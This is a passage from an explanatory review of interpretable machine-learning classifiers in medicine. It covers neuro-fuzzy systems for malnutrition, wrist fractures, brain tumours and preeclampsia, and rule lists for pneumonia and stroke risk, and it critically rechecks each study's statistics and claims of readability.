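ANFIS had a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 91.3%. Because there were so few children, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 68% to nearly 100% for sensitivity and from 72% to 99% for specificity. Genetic programming, which evolves a formula by repeatedly combining and selecting candidates, achieved the perfect score. Its true sensitivity could still be as low as 78%, and its formula has 471 parts, so people are unlikely to check it by hand.

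The AUCs add no information to the counts, because each reported value that can be checked is the average of the model's sensitivity and specificity. The AUC equals that average when a model gives only a yes or a no, so the researchers seem to have reduced ANFIS's graded output to a yes or no before using the AUC to measure how well it ranked the children. The minimum of 12 for the one-question tree follows from the same relationship, because no model in the study had an AUC below 0.813.

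That tree is a serious alternative to ANFIS. It classified at least 31 of the 38 children correctly, compared with 35 for ANFIS, and it uses the answer to one question instead of 30. A larger test group might confirm that the other 29 questions are worth asking, but this one is too small to tell.

The nurse and the doctors also looked at some of the same signs. The strongest predictor in two of the models was visible muscle loss in the thigh, which a doctor judging malnutrition would also notice. As in the headache study, some of the agreement comes from this overlap. Klanjšek and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors' judgement is partly subjective and that they did not test the models at another hospital. They also did not check calibration, because they considered 38 children too few. Their results reasonably support using a short checklist of physical signs, but they are not evidence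 for fuzzy rules.

### Wrist injuries and the starting point

Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, so the result can depend on where it starts. Shobayo, Saatchi and Ramlakhan (2025), in *Adaptive Neuro-Fuzzy Inference System Framework for Paediatric Wrist Injury Classification*, compared three starting points for a neuro-fuzzy network. They wanted to use heat images of injured wrists to spare some children an X-ray. Their data came from 40 children, 19 with a fracture and 21 with a sprain. The network had nine rules and three inputs that describe how temperatures vary across the wrist.

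The researchers trained the network on 80% of the children and tested it on the remaining eight, three of whom had fractures. They set the centres of the membership functions either at random or with one of two clustering methods. K-means assigns each child to one cluster, while fuzzy c-means lets a child belong partly to several.

| Starting centres | Fractures found (of 3) | Sprains cleared (of 5) | AUC | Training time |
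|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 194 seconds |
| K-means | 2 | 4 | 0.87 | 48 seconds |
| Fuzzy c-means | 1 | 4 | 0.66 | 6 seconds |

AUCs of 0.66 and 1.00 differ by very few patients here, because three fractures and five sprains form only 15 fracture-sprain pairs. The random start ranked all 15 correctly, k-means 13 and fuzzy c-means 10. Ranking a single fracture below all five sprains would lower the AUC from 1.00 to 0.67.

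The network with the random start also missed a fracture despite its perfect AUC. All three fractures scored higher than every sprain, but one scored below the cut-off of 0.5. A lower cut-off would have caught it, but nobody could have known which cut-off to use before seeing these eight children.

Shobayo and colleagues recommend k-means as the best balance of speed and accuracy. They also compare the 88% accuracy from a random start with the 77.5% they had earlier achieved with an ordinary neural network on the same group of children. The 88% represents seven of eight cases, and a model that is right 77.5% of the time has about a 43% chance of doing at least that well, so the comparison does not show that either network is more accurate. The article also reports only one run from a random start, and another run might have given a different result.

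The size of the network makes such instability likely. Each of the nine rules has two formulas, one for each output, and each formula has four coefficients. That makes 72 coefficients to fit with data from 32 children, not counting the parameters of the membership functions. Training from different starting points can then produce different rule bases that fit the data about equally well, and a doctor would have no good reason to believe one over another. Shobayo and colleagues write that clinicians can scrutinise each rule, but they do not print any of the rules.

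### A brain tumour rule in full

*Radiomics-driven neuro-fuzzy framework for rule generation to enhance explainability* (Mayeta-Revilla, Cavieres and colleagues, 2025) does print its rules. The researchers used ANFIS to tell tumour from healthy tissue in brain scans. They started with 218 measurements of brightness, texture and shape, taken from small windows of each image, and kept only three. They described two of these with three words each and the third with two words, which gave 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 rules. Experts helped to set the ranges for the words. The researchers used particle swarm optimisation instead of the hybrid method. In particle swarm optimisation, many candidate solutions move through the range of possible values and are drawn towards the best found so far.

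Here is rule 7, with each measurement on a scale from 0 to 1:

- IF energy (x₁) is medium, AND cluster shape (x₂) is low, AND grey-level non-uniformity (x₃) is low, THEN
  - healthy score = 5.41 + 0.81x₁ + 3.50x₂ − 9.63x₃
  - tumour score = 3.60 + 2.34x₁ − 5.49x₂ + 1.98x₃

Energy is the sum of the squared brightness values in the window. The other two describe texture after the software has filtered the image. A radiologist can recognise swelling around a tumour but cannot estimate filtered grey-level non-uniformity by eye, and has no clinical experience of what counts as a low value.

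The words in the antecedent do not determine which tissue the rule favours. Suppose energy is 0.5, and cluster shape and non-uniformity are both 0.1. The healthy score is 5.20 and the tumour score is 4.42, so the rule favours healthy tissue. If non-uniformity rises to 0.25, which most people would still call low, the scores become 3.76 and 4.72, and the rule favours a tumour. The final classification depends on a weighted average over all 18 rules, which together contain 144 coefficients.

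An engineer who works with image measurements could follow this calculation and check it for mistakes. That is useful, but it is not the clinical interpretability that Mayeta-Revilla and colleagues claim. They do not report asking any radiologists to use the rules.

ANFIS classified 95.20% of the test windows correctly. The abstract gives the higher figure of 95.43%, which is the accuracy of a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. ANFIS was about as accurate as the best of the other models, which suggests that cutting the inputs to three reduced accuracy only slightly. About 86% of the windows showed healthy tissue, so labelling every window healthy would have been about 86% accurate.

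The study's nearly 250,000 test windows came from a public collection of scans from only 366 patients. Windows from the same brain resemble each other, so they carry much less information than the same number of patients would. The accuracy of ANFIS also varied surprisingly little across training runs on different parts of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, compared with 3.8 to 7.8 for the six other models. The article treats this as a sign of robustness but does not explain why accuracy varied so much more for every other model on the same data.

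### Eight rules for developmental disability

A larger sample of patients should make the rules more reliable. Alanazi, Alqazlan and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for early developmental disability detection*, had data on 5,000 children aged one to six from 12 early childhood centres, including 689 with a diagnosed disability. The researchers calculated 11 inputs from the children's scores for cognition, behaviour, motor skills and social interaction, and from other details such as family history. With three words per input, a rule for every combination would have meant 177,147 rules, but they fixed the number at eight.

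The program, not experts, produced these eight rules by starting with evenly spaced curves for "low", "medium" and "high" and adjusting them by gradient descent. The article prints none of the rules. Instead, it ranks the inputs by how much accuracy changes when the program sets each one to zero. This is a post hoc explanation, which readable rules should make unnecessary.

It also shows the trained curves, in which "low" and "high" motor skills ended up close together in the lower part of the scale. A rule that begins "IF motor skills are high" could therefore apply to a child with poor motor skills. Alanazi and colleagues attribute the pattern to a complex relationship between motor skills and diagnosis. A simpler explanation is that training for accuracy alone moved the curves away from the ordinary meanings of "low" and "high".

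The main results are an accuracy of 96.0%, a sensitivity of 87.5%, a specificity of 97.6% and an AUC of 0.925. They come from 100 children, although the article describes setting aside 20% of the sample, which would be 1,000 children. Sixteen of the 100 had a disability, and the system identified 14 of them.

The researchers also trained and tested the model five times on different parts of the full data set and recommend relying on that average accuracy, which was 89.2%. A program that never flagged anyone would reach 86.2%. But the 89.2% does not fit the other averages from the same test, a sensitivity of 84.3% and a specificity of 95.1%. With 13.8% of the children affected, these would give an accuracy of

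0.138 × 84.3% + 0.862 × 95.1% = 93.6%.

At least one of the three figures must be wrong.

The four scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.02 to 0.03), which is strange because children who do well in one area of development usually do fairly well in others. Even without that tendency, the correlations should be about 0.05 to 0.07, because the children with a disability had lower average scores in all four areas. Alanazi and colleagues take the near-zero correlations as confirmation that each score measures something different. Someone should check how the data were produced before a clinic relies on the model.

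The system also reports its confidence in a misleading way. In the article's example, it predicts that a child has no disability "with 87.2% confidence". This number is the distance between the predicted risk and 0.5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The predicted risk is about 6%, which means a chance of about 94% that the child has no disability. Most doctors would assume that this chance was 87.2%. The researchers aimed to provide calibrated confidence measures, but they report no check of calibration.

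### Keeping the rules few and short

Designers can limit the size of a rule base in several ways. The brain tumour study used only three inputs, and the headache program split its rules into levels. Clustering creates rules only in regions of the input space that contain patients, though in the malnutrition study it left just one rule. Designers can also prune rules after training, as they did for a preeclampsia classifier.

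Shorter consequents would help too. MathWorks' software can train ANFIS with a constant at the end of each rule instead of a formula. With constants, the 18 brain tumour rules would contain 36 numbers after THEN instead of 144, and each rule would always favour the same tissue. Accuracy might suffer, and Mayeta-Revilla and colleagues did not test this version. The problem with the malnutrition model would also have been easier to see with constants, because a system with one rule and one constant gives every child the same score.

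*KANFIS* (Yong, Pei and colleagues, 2026) adds the membership degrees in a rule instead of multiplying them, and gives each degree its own weight. An extra input then adds a term to each rule instead of multiplying the number of rules. During training, one penalty pushes each rule to use few inputs, and another discourages rules from firing for the same cases. On a spam email dataset, the penalties cut the average number of inputs per rule by 64%.

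Addition also changes what AND means. One of the printed rules concerns patients whose systolic blood pressure (the upper number) is high and whose diastolic pressure (the lower number) is medium. It adds this amount to the score for high risk:

4.06 × (7.28 × degree of "systolic high" + 2.09 × degree of "diastolic medium").

If a patient's systolic pressure is fully "high" but the diastolic pressure is not "medium" at all, the rule still contributes 78% of its maximum. In ANFIS it would contribute nothing, because one of the two degrees is zero. A doctor who reads the AND in the usual way will misunderstand the rule.

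Yong and colleagues report that KANFIS often needs only one layer of rules. A one-layer model adds up a separate effect for each measurement, so it cannot represent a combination that matters only when both parts are present. For example, high blood pressure has the same effect on the score at every age. Such a model can be good, and it is easy to read if the designers draw one curve per measurement, but writing it as IF-THEN rules wrongly suggests that it handles combinations.

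Another printed rule shows how easily people can find a medical reason for whatever a model has learned. If age is high, the rule changes the score for high risk by −0.30 × 2.81 × the degree to which age counts as high, so it *lowers* the score by up to 0.85. Beside it, Yong and colleagues explain that advanced age increases cardiovascular risk. The rule could fit this explanation only if it lowered the scores for low and medium risk even more, but the table does not give those formulas.

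The researchers tested KANFIS on benchmark data sets, which are shared so that methods can be compared. Some are medical, but the article describes no trial in a clinic or test with doctors. On a breast cancer data set, KANFIS reached 99.1% accuracy, the same as an ordinary neural network, while a version of ANFIS with clustering reached 97.4%. These percentages fit a test set of 114 records, which would make the difference two records. Strengthening the penalties to simplify the rules lowered accuracy to 94.7%, which would mean five more errors. KANFIS had a larger advantage on the health records that produced the blood pressure and age rules, where it classified 79.3% correctly and standard ANFIS 74.4%.

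## A preeclampsia classifier cut from 76 rules to six

KANFIS keeps its rules short by penalising long ones during training. Another approach is to learn many rules and then discard most of them. In *An Explainable Fuzzy Framework for Assessing Preeclampsia Classification*, Salinas, Velandia and colleagues (2025) did this for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy in which blood pressure rises after the 20th week, often with damage to organs such as the kidneys or liver. Their program learned 76 rules from patient records and kept six, which the article prints in full.

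The researchers pooled three published datasets. Seven of 438 women from Cambridge, England, had preeclampsia, as did 31 of 100 women from India and all 34 women from Thailand. The article reports 72 cases among 574 women, although the three groups add up to 572. The program used five variables: body mass index, age, number of births, weeks of pregnancy and mean arterial pressure. Mean arterial pressure is one third of the upper blood pressure reading plus two thirds of the lower one. A reading of 140/90, the usual threshold for high blood pressure in pregnancy, gives about 107.

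High blood pressure is part of the definition of preeclampsia, and the data come from the last three months of pregnancy. The classifier therefore detects the disorder partly by a defining sign and does not predict it months ahead.

Pooling the datasets also meant that any difference between the countries could look like a risk factor, because 65 of the 72 ill women came from India or Thailand, while 431 of the 502 others came from Cambridge. Age is an obvious candidate, since the Cambridge women were 33 on average and the Indian women 24.

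The Indian study had not recorded BMI, so the researchers estimated it statistically. Their table gives a minimum of 26.23 for the ill Indian women and a maximum of 26.21 for the others. Real BMIs would not separate the two groups so neatly. The estimates may have drawn on the diagnosis itself, or on blood pressure as a stand-in for it. The table also gives the ill women's average BMI as 25.98, which is below their minimum, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

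### From a fuzzy tree to a Pareto front

The 76 rules came from a fuzzy decision tree. The program divided each measurement into four fuzzy sets, from "very low" to "high", and split the patients on the measurement whose sets best separated ill women from the others. It then split each branch the same way. Unlike in the thyroid tree, borderline patients already counted partially in both branches during training.

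To compare possible splits, the program used entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share p of the group is ill, its entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This measure is 0 when everyone in the group has the same diagnosis, 1 when half are ill, and about 0.54 for the whole sample. Each path through the finished tree became a rule, with one weight for preeclampsia and one for its absence. The article gives the number of rules as 76 in one place and 82 in another.

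The researchers shortened this list with SK-MOEFS, a free software library (Gallo, Ferrari and colleagues, 2020). The library starts with candidate rule bases, each a selection of rules from the tree. It then repeatedly makes random changes to the candidates and combines parts of different ones. A change can remove a rule, delete a condition from a rule or move the peak of a fuzzy set. The library scores every candidate on its accuracy and its total number of conditions.

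These two goals conflict, so there is usually no single best candidate. Suppose four rule bases have these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Rule base | Conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 94% |
| B | 20 | 90% |
| C | 12 | 91% |
| D | 5 | 85% |

C is both shorter and more accurate than B, so there is no reason to choose B. Among A, C and D, higher accuracy always requires more conditions. These three form the Pareto front, the set of candidates for which no other candidate is better on one goal without being worse on the other. The search produces the front, and a person then has to choose from it. *NeuroRule* (2026) describes the same kind of search for rules that imitate a neural network, also using accuracy and the number of conditions as goals.

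Gallo and colleagues' software labels the most accurate candidate classifier FIRST, the middle one MEDIAN and the shortest LAST. Salinas and colleagues chose settings under which the shortest candidate was good at detecting women with preeclampsia. Their six rules have 12 conditions in total.

### Reading the six rules

| Rule | IF | Weight for no preeclampsia | Weight for preeclampsia |
|---|---|---|---|
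| 1 | pressure is very low AND BMI is high | 0.836 | 0.164 |
| 2 | pressure is low AND BMI is low | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3 | pressure is low | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 4 | pressure is high | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| 5 | pressure is high AND BMI is very low AND age is low | 0.792 | 0.208 |
| 6 | pressure is high AND BMI is medium AND age is low | 0.335 | 0.664 |

The number of births and the weeks of pregnancy have dropped out. Each word in the rules fits perfectly at one value, and its membership degree falls to 0 at the peaks of the neighbouring words:

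| Measurement | Very low | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | 62 | 89 | 101 | 133 |
| BMI | 17 | 21 | 30 | 43 |
| Age | 18 | 26 | 31 | 45 |

Some of these words would mislead a clinician. A BMI of 30, which doctors classify as obese, counts as "medium". A blood pressure of 140/90 is "high" only to degree 0.17, and a pressure is not fully "high" until about 180/110.

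The high-pressure rule looks medically obvious, but its weights of 0.480 and 0.520 are nearly equal. The rule is still somewhat informative, because only 12.5% of the whole sample was ill. That percentage reflects how the researchers assembled the sample, so 0.520 is not the risk for a pregnant woman with high blood pressure in an ordinary clinic.

Rule 5 would worry an obstetrician because it predicts that a thin young woman with high blood pressure does not have preeclampsia. High body weight is a known risk factor, but being thin does not rule out the disorder in a woman whose blood pressure has already risen. She would need urine and blood tests, which the program does not use.

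Rule 5 may instead reflect where the women came from. As printed, the fuzzy set for "very low" BMI ends at about 21, below every estimated BMI in the Indian data, and all the Thai women were ill. The healthy women who matched the rule must therefore have come almost entirely from Cambridge, where few of the sampled women had preeclampsia.

No rule uses "medium" pressure. "Low" ends and "high" begins at the same value, 101, so the low-pressure and high-pressure rules never fire for the same woman, which brings back a sharp boundary. For a 35-year-old with a blood pressure of 130/86, only rules that predict no preeclampsia can fire. At 130/87, only the high-pressure rule fires, and it predicts preeclampsia.

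### When two rules disagree

Everyone who fits rule 5 or rule 6 also fits the high-pressure rule, so the program needs a way to combine them. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2025) describes two common ways. The program can use only the rule with the highest firing strength, or multiply each rule's weights by its firing strength and add up the results.

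The choice matters for a 24-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 160/100 and a BMI of 18.3. Her pressure is "high" to degree 0.59, her BMI "very low" to degree 0.75 and her age "low" to degree 0.71. The high-pressure rule fires at 0.59, and rule 5 fires at 0.59 × 0.75 × 0.71 = 0.31. If the strongest rule decides, the prediction is preeclampsia. If the program adds the weights, her score for preeclampsia is

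(0.59 × 0.520 + 0.31 × 0.208) / (0.59 + 0.31) = 0.41,

and the prediction is no preeclampsia.

With the first method, rule 5 could never change a prediction, because it adds conditions to the high-pressure rule and so cannot fire more strongly. With the second, rule 5 prevails once it fires at 7% of the high-pressure rule's strength, because the high-pressure rule favours preeclampsia by only 0.04 while rule 5 counts against it by 0.584.

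Salinas and colleagues are unclear about how they combined the rules' outputs. Their text mentions taking the minimum, while a figure caption mentions OR or a sum, followed by defuzzification. Their two example patients' scores, 0.41 and 0.59, are close to what adding would give. The patient who scored 0.41 had preeclampsia, and the program missed it.

If the program adds the weights, it flags every woman whose mean arterial pressure is above 101, unless she is young and thin, and no one else. This summary is easier to understand than the six rules, but a doctor could not get it from any one of them. A doctor who read only the high-pressure rule would expect the program to flag the 24-year-old. To predict its answer, the doctor has to know which other rules apply and how the program combines them.

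### Results before and after the cut

With 82 rules, the program found 63% of the women with preeclampsia, and 80% of the women it flagged had the condition. With six rules, it found 88%, but only 60% of those it flagged had the condition. Overall accuracy fell from 93% to 91%. Removing rules had much the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging a woman, with fewer missed cases and more false alarms. The comparison is rough because the percentages appear to come from test groups with different numbers of ill women, 19 before the cut and 18 after it.

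The researchers compared the six rules with an ordinary decision tree and a random forest. The reported percentages fit these counts in a test group of 144 women:

| Model | Ill women found (of 18) | False alarms (of 126) | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 15 | 5 | 94% | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 15 | 8 | 92% | 0.95 |
| Six fuzzy rules | 16 | 11 | 91% | 0.89 |

The fuzzy model had the lowest accuracy and AUC of the three models, although Salinas and colleagues write in their abstract that it outperformed other standard interpretable models. Its advantage in sensitivity came from correctly identifying one more woman, and the 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 18 is about 65% to 99%.

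The search for settings also favoured the fuzzy model. The researchers tried 10,368 combinations, ten times each, and one of their criteria was that the shortest rule base should detect ill women better than the traditional models did. They describe no separate group of patients for this choice, so the selection may explain why the fuzzy model found the extra woman.

They then tested the models on 199 more women, 85 of whom were ill. The number of ill women matches a dataset from Vietnam, but the article's conclusion says this group came from England, India and Thailand. The random forest classified all 199 correctly and the decision tree 196, so the ill women in this group were probably easy to tell from the others.

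The six rules identified 73 ill women, missed three and raised no false alarms. For ten other women, no rule fired, so the program gave no answer. The reported sensitivity of 96% excludes these ten, but the counts imply that nine of them were ill. Counting those nine as missed cases lowers sensitivity to 86%.

Going by the printed fuzzy sets, the six rules give a woman no answer only if her mean arterial pressure is exactly at the peak of "medium" or outside the range from 62 to 133. Taken literally, the definition of "high" drops to 0 above 133, and pressures in the Vietnamese data went up to 163. Salinas and colleagues present the missing answers as caution, but the program may have been unable to classify the women with the most dangerous blood pressures. Extending "high" upwards without limit would fix this, and readers can see the need for it in the two tables.

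### What makes a rule base readable

The search that produced the six rules measured readability by the number of conditions. In *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011) reviewed measures of interpretability and sorted them by whether they concern size or meaning, and whether they apply to the rules or to the fuzzy sets.

| | Rules | Fuzzy sets |
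|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of rules, number of conditions | Number of measurements, number of sets |
| Meaning | Consistency, rules firing at once, closeness to the thing modelled | Coverage, normalisation, distinguishability, complementarity |

The preeclampsia classifier is very small, with six rules that average two conditions each and use three measurements in total. At most two rules apply to any woman, which helps because overlapping rules can make even a short list complicated. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues calculate that a fuzzy rule base with n rules may need up to n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ crisp rules to reproduce its decisions. For six rules the limit is 192, though real rule bases usually need far fewer.

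Consistency means that rules with similar conditions should have similar conclusions. The high-pressure rule and rule 5 are inconsistent wherever they overlap. Pota and Esposito, in *Insights into Interpretability of Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, use another measure, rule clearness, which is the product of each rule's larger weight. A value of 1 would mean that every rule is certain. The six preeclampsia rules score 0.23, and would score 0.44 without the high-pressure rule.

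Among the measures for fuzzy sets, coverage requires every possible value to belong to at least one set. The preeclampsia sets don't meet this requirement, because pressures above 133 belong to none of them. Normalisation requires each set to reach a degree of 1 somewhere. Distinguishability requires the words to have clearly different meanings, and complementarity requires a value's degrees to add up to about 1. The preeclampsia sets meet the last three requirements by design, because each triangle ends where the next one peaks.

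Yet the sets still label a BMI of 30 "medium", so tidy sets can disagree with medical usage. Gacto and colleagues also describe relative measures, which compare the learned sets with definitions supplied by the user. Comparing them with the standard BMI categories would have exposed this mismatch. Gacto and colleagues note that most studies count rules or conditions, and that researchers have not agreed on measures of meaning. None of the measures in the table involves asking doctors whether they understand the rules.

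The table also does not show how stable the rules are, which was already a concern with the wrist injury network. Researchers can test stability by drawing many random samples from the same records, learning a new rule base from each and counting how often each rule reappears. Salinas and colleagues ran about 100 promising settings 100 times each, but they used these runs to judge performance and did not report how often the same rules appeared. A stability test would be particularly useful for rule 5.

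### Exception rules and a faster tree

Rule 5 is in effect an exception to the high-pressure rule. In *Explainable classifier with adaptive optimisation for medical data*, Trillo, Del Moral and colleagues (2026) build such exceptions deliberately. Their program first learns general rules, using three words for each measurement. It then uses five words for each measurement to look for narrower rules that apply to part of the area a general rule covers. An exception must predict a different class from the general rule and have at least as high a weight. Finally, an evolutionary search selects the rules to keep and shifts the fuzzy sets sideways.

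For each rule, the program multiplies the smallest degree to which the patient meets any of the conditions by the rule's weight. The rule with the highest result determines the classification. For the 24-year-old with a blood pressure of 160/100, this would give 0.59 × 0.520 = 0.31 for the general high-pressure rule and 0.59 × 0.792 = 0.47 for rule 5, the exception, so the exception would apply. If her BMI were "very low" only to degree 0.3, the exception would get 0.24 and the general rule would apply. An exception therefore takes precedence only for patients who fit it well. The doctor also has to remember that "high" covers a different range in a three-word scale than in a five-word one.

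Trillo and colleagues tested the method on nine public datasets with 106 to 830 records each. They compared it with FARC-HD, an earlier fuzzy rule learner that has no exceptions. The averages over the nine datasets are:

| Method | Accuracy | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| General rules with exceptions | 80.1% | 6.4 |
| FARC-HD, three words | 77.1% | 9.4 |
| FARC-HD, five words | 78.0% | 20.0 |

More than four fifths of the gain over three-word FARC-HD comes from two datasets, one on bacteria and one on 106 samples of breast tissue. On the breast tissue dataset, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 84.2%. Five-word FARC-HD reached 83.3% with 50 rules, but by allowing exceptions, the new method needed only nine. On three other datasets, for diabetes, breast cancer and liver disease, the search kept no exceptions and accuracy did not change.

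As printed, the formula meant to keep the rule base small favors longer rule lists. It subtracts a penalty of 0.01 × (candidate rules) / (selected rules + 1) from the accuracy. With 100 candidates, a program that selects four rules loses 0.20, while one that selects nine loses only 0.10. This may be a misprint, since the text describes a penalty on too many rules.

Evolutionary searches are also slow, because they have to test thousands of candidates. Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, avoid this by adding one condition at a time. At each step, their program picks the condition that best separates the classes and never revises earlier choices. They compared it with a genetic fuzzy classifier and two standard decision-tree methods, CART and C4.5, on ten datasets, five of them medical:

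| Method | Accuracy, all ten | Accuracy, five medical | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast fuzzy tree | 76.9% | 72.6% | 10.4 | 2.3 |
| Genetic fuzzy classifier | 76.9% | 72.7% | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| CART | 81.8% | 74.5% | 39.8 | 5.8 |
| C4.5 | 83.6% | 81.1% | 131.9 | 8.1 |

Adjusting the fuzzy sets to the data raised the fast tree's overall average accuracy to 79.7%, but most of that gain came from one artificial dataset. The average for the medical datasets hardly changed. The fast tree's accuracy stayed at 65.1% on the diabetes dataset and 65.4% on the heart disease dataset. Those are exactly the percentages of people in each dataset without the disease, so classifying everyone as healthy would have been equally accurate.

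The fast tree's speed could still help in testing whether the rules are stable. With 10,000 records, it trained in less than 100 seconds, while the genetic classifier took more than 10,000 seconds. Learning a new rule base from each of 100 random samples would therefore take under three hours instead of more than eleven days.

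## Rule lists and point scores learned from large patient records

Most of the fuzzy classifiers described so far learned from a few hundred patients, so chance or the source of the records could easily produce a misleading rule. Chance matters less with thousands of patients, but a pattern can be real in the records and still be dangerous when a hospital acts on it. The best-known example is a rule about asthma.

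### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They wanted to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Two of the researchers, Bruce Buchanan and Greg Cooper, had worked on MYCIN. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened. The most accurate models were neural networks, which on one dataset reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a program that learned IF-THEN rules. It was less accurate, but anyone could read its output, which included this rule:

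- IF the patient has a history of asthma, THEN the risk of dying from pneumonia is lower.

Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), reports that the researchers showed the rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

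Suppose 20% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home but only 5% die in intensive care, while 11% of other patients die (the numbers are invented). If every asthmatic patient goes to intensive care, the records contain only the 5% death rate. A model trained on them correctly predicts that asthmatic patients are less likely to die than others. If a hospital uses this prediction to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients lose the intensive care that made the prediction true, and their risk of death rises to 20%.

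Ordinary accuracy tests would not detect the problem, because the asthma rule makes predictions more accurate for new patients from the same hospitals, where those with asthma also received intensive care. External validation would not detect it either if the other hospitals treated asthma the same way. The researchers found the problem because they could read the rule and knew enough to doubt it.

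The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they worried about other patterns they could not see. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. The researchers therefore decided to use only readable models, such as logistic regression, on patients, even if these were less accurate. The regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix this by changing one weight.

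Reading the rules had not revealed every such pattern. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients, 1,542 of whom had died. It adds up a separate curve for each measurement and a few terms for pairs of measurements:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

Each term appears as a graph. The asthma graph showed a lower risk, as the 1990s project had found. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, which that project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate graph revealed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the data used 0 for every normal rate.

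An expert can repair such a model by flattening or redrawing a curve. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining is riskier, because related findings in these records, such as wheezing, can take over its effect. Whether the model needs repair depends on its purpose. In his slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited version a good model for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen under the care patients actually receive.

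In 4,352 test patients, the readable model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The older neural network had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this dataset, roughly level with the readable model. Making the model readable therefore reduced its accuracy little, if at all, although a doctor would have to look at 56 graphs to check the whole model.

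### A stroke list learned from insurance records

People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, have a higher risk of stroke, and doctors use the CHADS2 score to help decide who should take blood thinners. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A panel of experts chose the points. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) tried to learn an equally short model from data.

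The Bayesian Rule Lists method produces an ordered list of rules. The program reads down the list and uses only the first rule that fits the patient, so unlike the preeclampsia classifier, it does not have to combine conflicting rules.

The program builds the list in four steps:

1. It collects every single condition, and every pair of conditions, that is common enough in the records. For stroke this gave about 2,200 possible antecedents.
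2. It gives each possible list a prior probability, which is higher for short lists with short antecedents.
3. Starting from a random list, it repeatedly moves, adds or removes a rule. It spends most of its time on lists with a high posterior probability, which is proportional to the prior probability multiplied by how well the list fits the records.
4. From the lists it has visited, it picks the most probable one of about average length.

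The risk attached to each rule is

(patients with a stroke + 1) / (all patients who reach the rule and fit it + 2).

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimated risk away from 0 and 1 when it is based on few patients. In the thyroid tree, a path with one benign nodule gave a cancer risk of 0. This formula would give 1/3, with a 95% interval from 1% to 84%.

Letham and colleagues used insurance claims from Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. They found 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation and records for a year before and a year after the diagnosis. Of these, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke in the year after. The program could choose from 4,146 drugs and conditions, as well as age and sex. One of the lists it produced was:

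| | Condition | Stroke risk within a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| IF | paralysis of one side of the body AND age over 60 | 58.9% (53.8–63.8) |
| ELSE IF | cerebrovascular disorder (an earlier stroke) | 47.8% (44.8–50.7) |
| ELSE IF | transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% (19.5–28.4) |
| ELSE IF | narrowed or blocked neck artery, without a stroke | 15.8% (12.2–19.6) |
| ELSE IF | altered state of consciousness AND age over 60 | 16.0% (12.2–20.2) |
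| ELSE IF | age 70 or under | 4.6% (3.9–5.4) |
| ELSE | | 8.7% (7.9–9.6) |

The intervals show how much evidence supports each rule, which the fuzzy probability tree did not show. Their widths suggest that even the smallest group contained about 300 patients.

A doctor reading one rule must take the earlier ones into account. The 4.6% for people aged 70 or under applies only if none of the earlier conditions do, so a 65-year-old with an earlier stroke has a risk of 47.8%. The list also leaves out heart failure, high blood pressure and diabetes. A 76-year-old with none of the listed conditions gets 8.7% whether they have all three of these or none, although their CHADS2 score would be 4 with all three and 1 with none.

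The risks look too high for general use. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, reproduce the CHADS2 table, which gives a risk of 4.0% for an earlier stroke alone and 18.2% for the maximum score. The Medicaid patients may have been sicker, and claims for the continuing care of an old stroke may have looked like claims for a new one. Requiring a full year of records after the diagnosis would probably have excluded people who died during that year, including those who died of a stroke.

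Letham and colleagues measured the AUC by cross-validation, dividing the patients into five parts and testing on each part a model trained on the other four:

| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Average of many rule lists | 0.775 |
| Random forest | 0.774 |
| Logistic regression that drops weak predictors | 0.767 |
| Single rule list | 0.756 |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 |
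| Decision trees (CART and C5.0) | 0.704 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc, an extension of CHADS2 | 0.677 |

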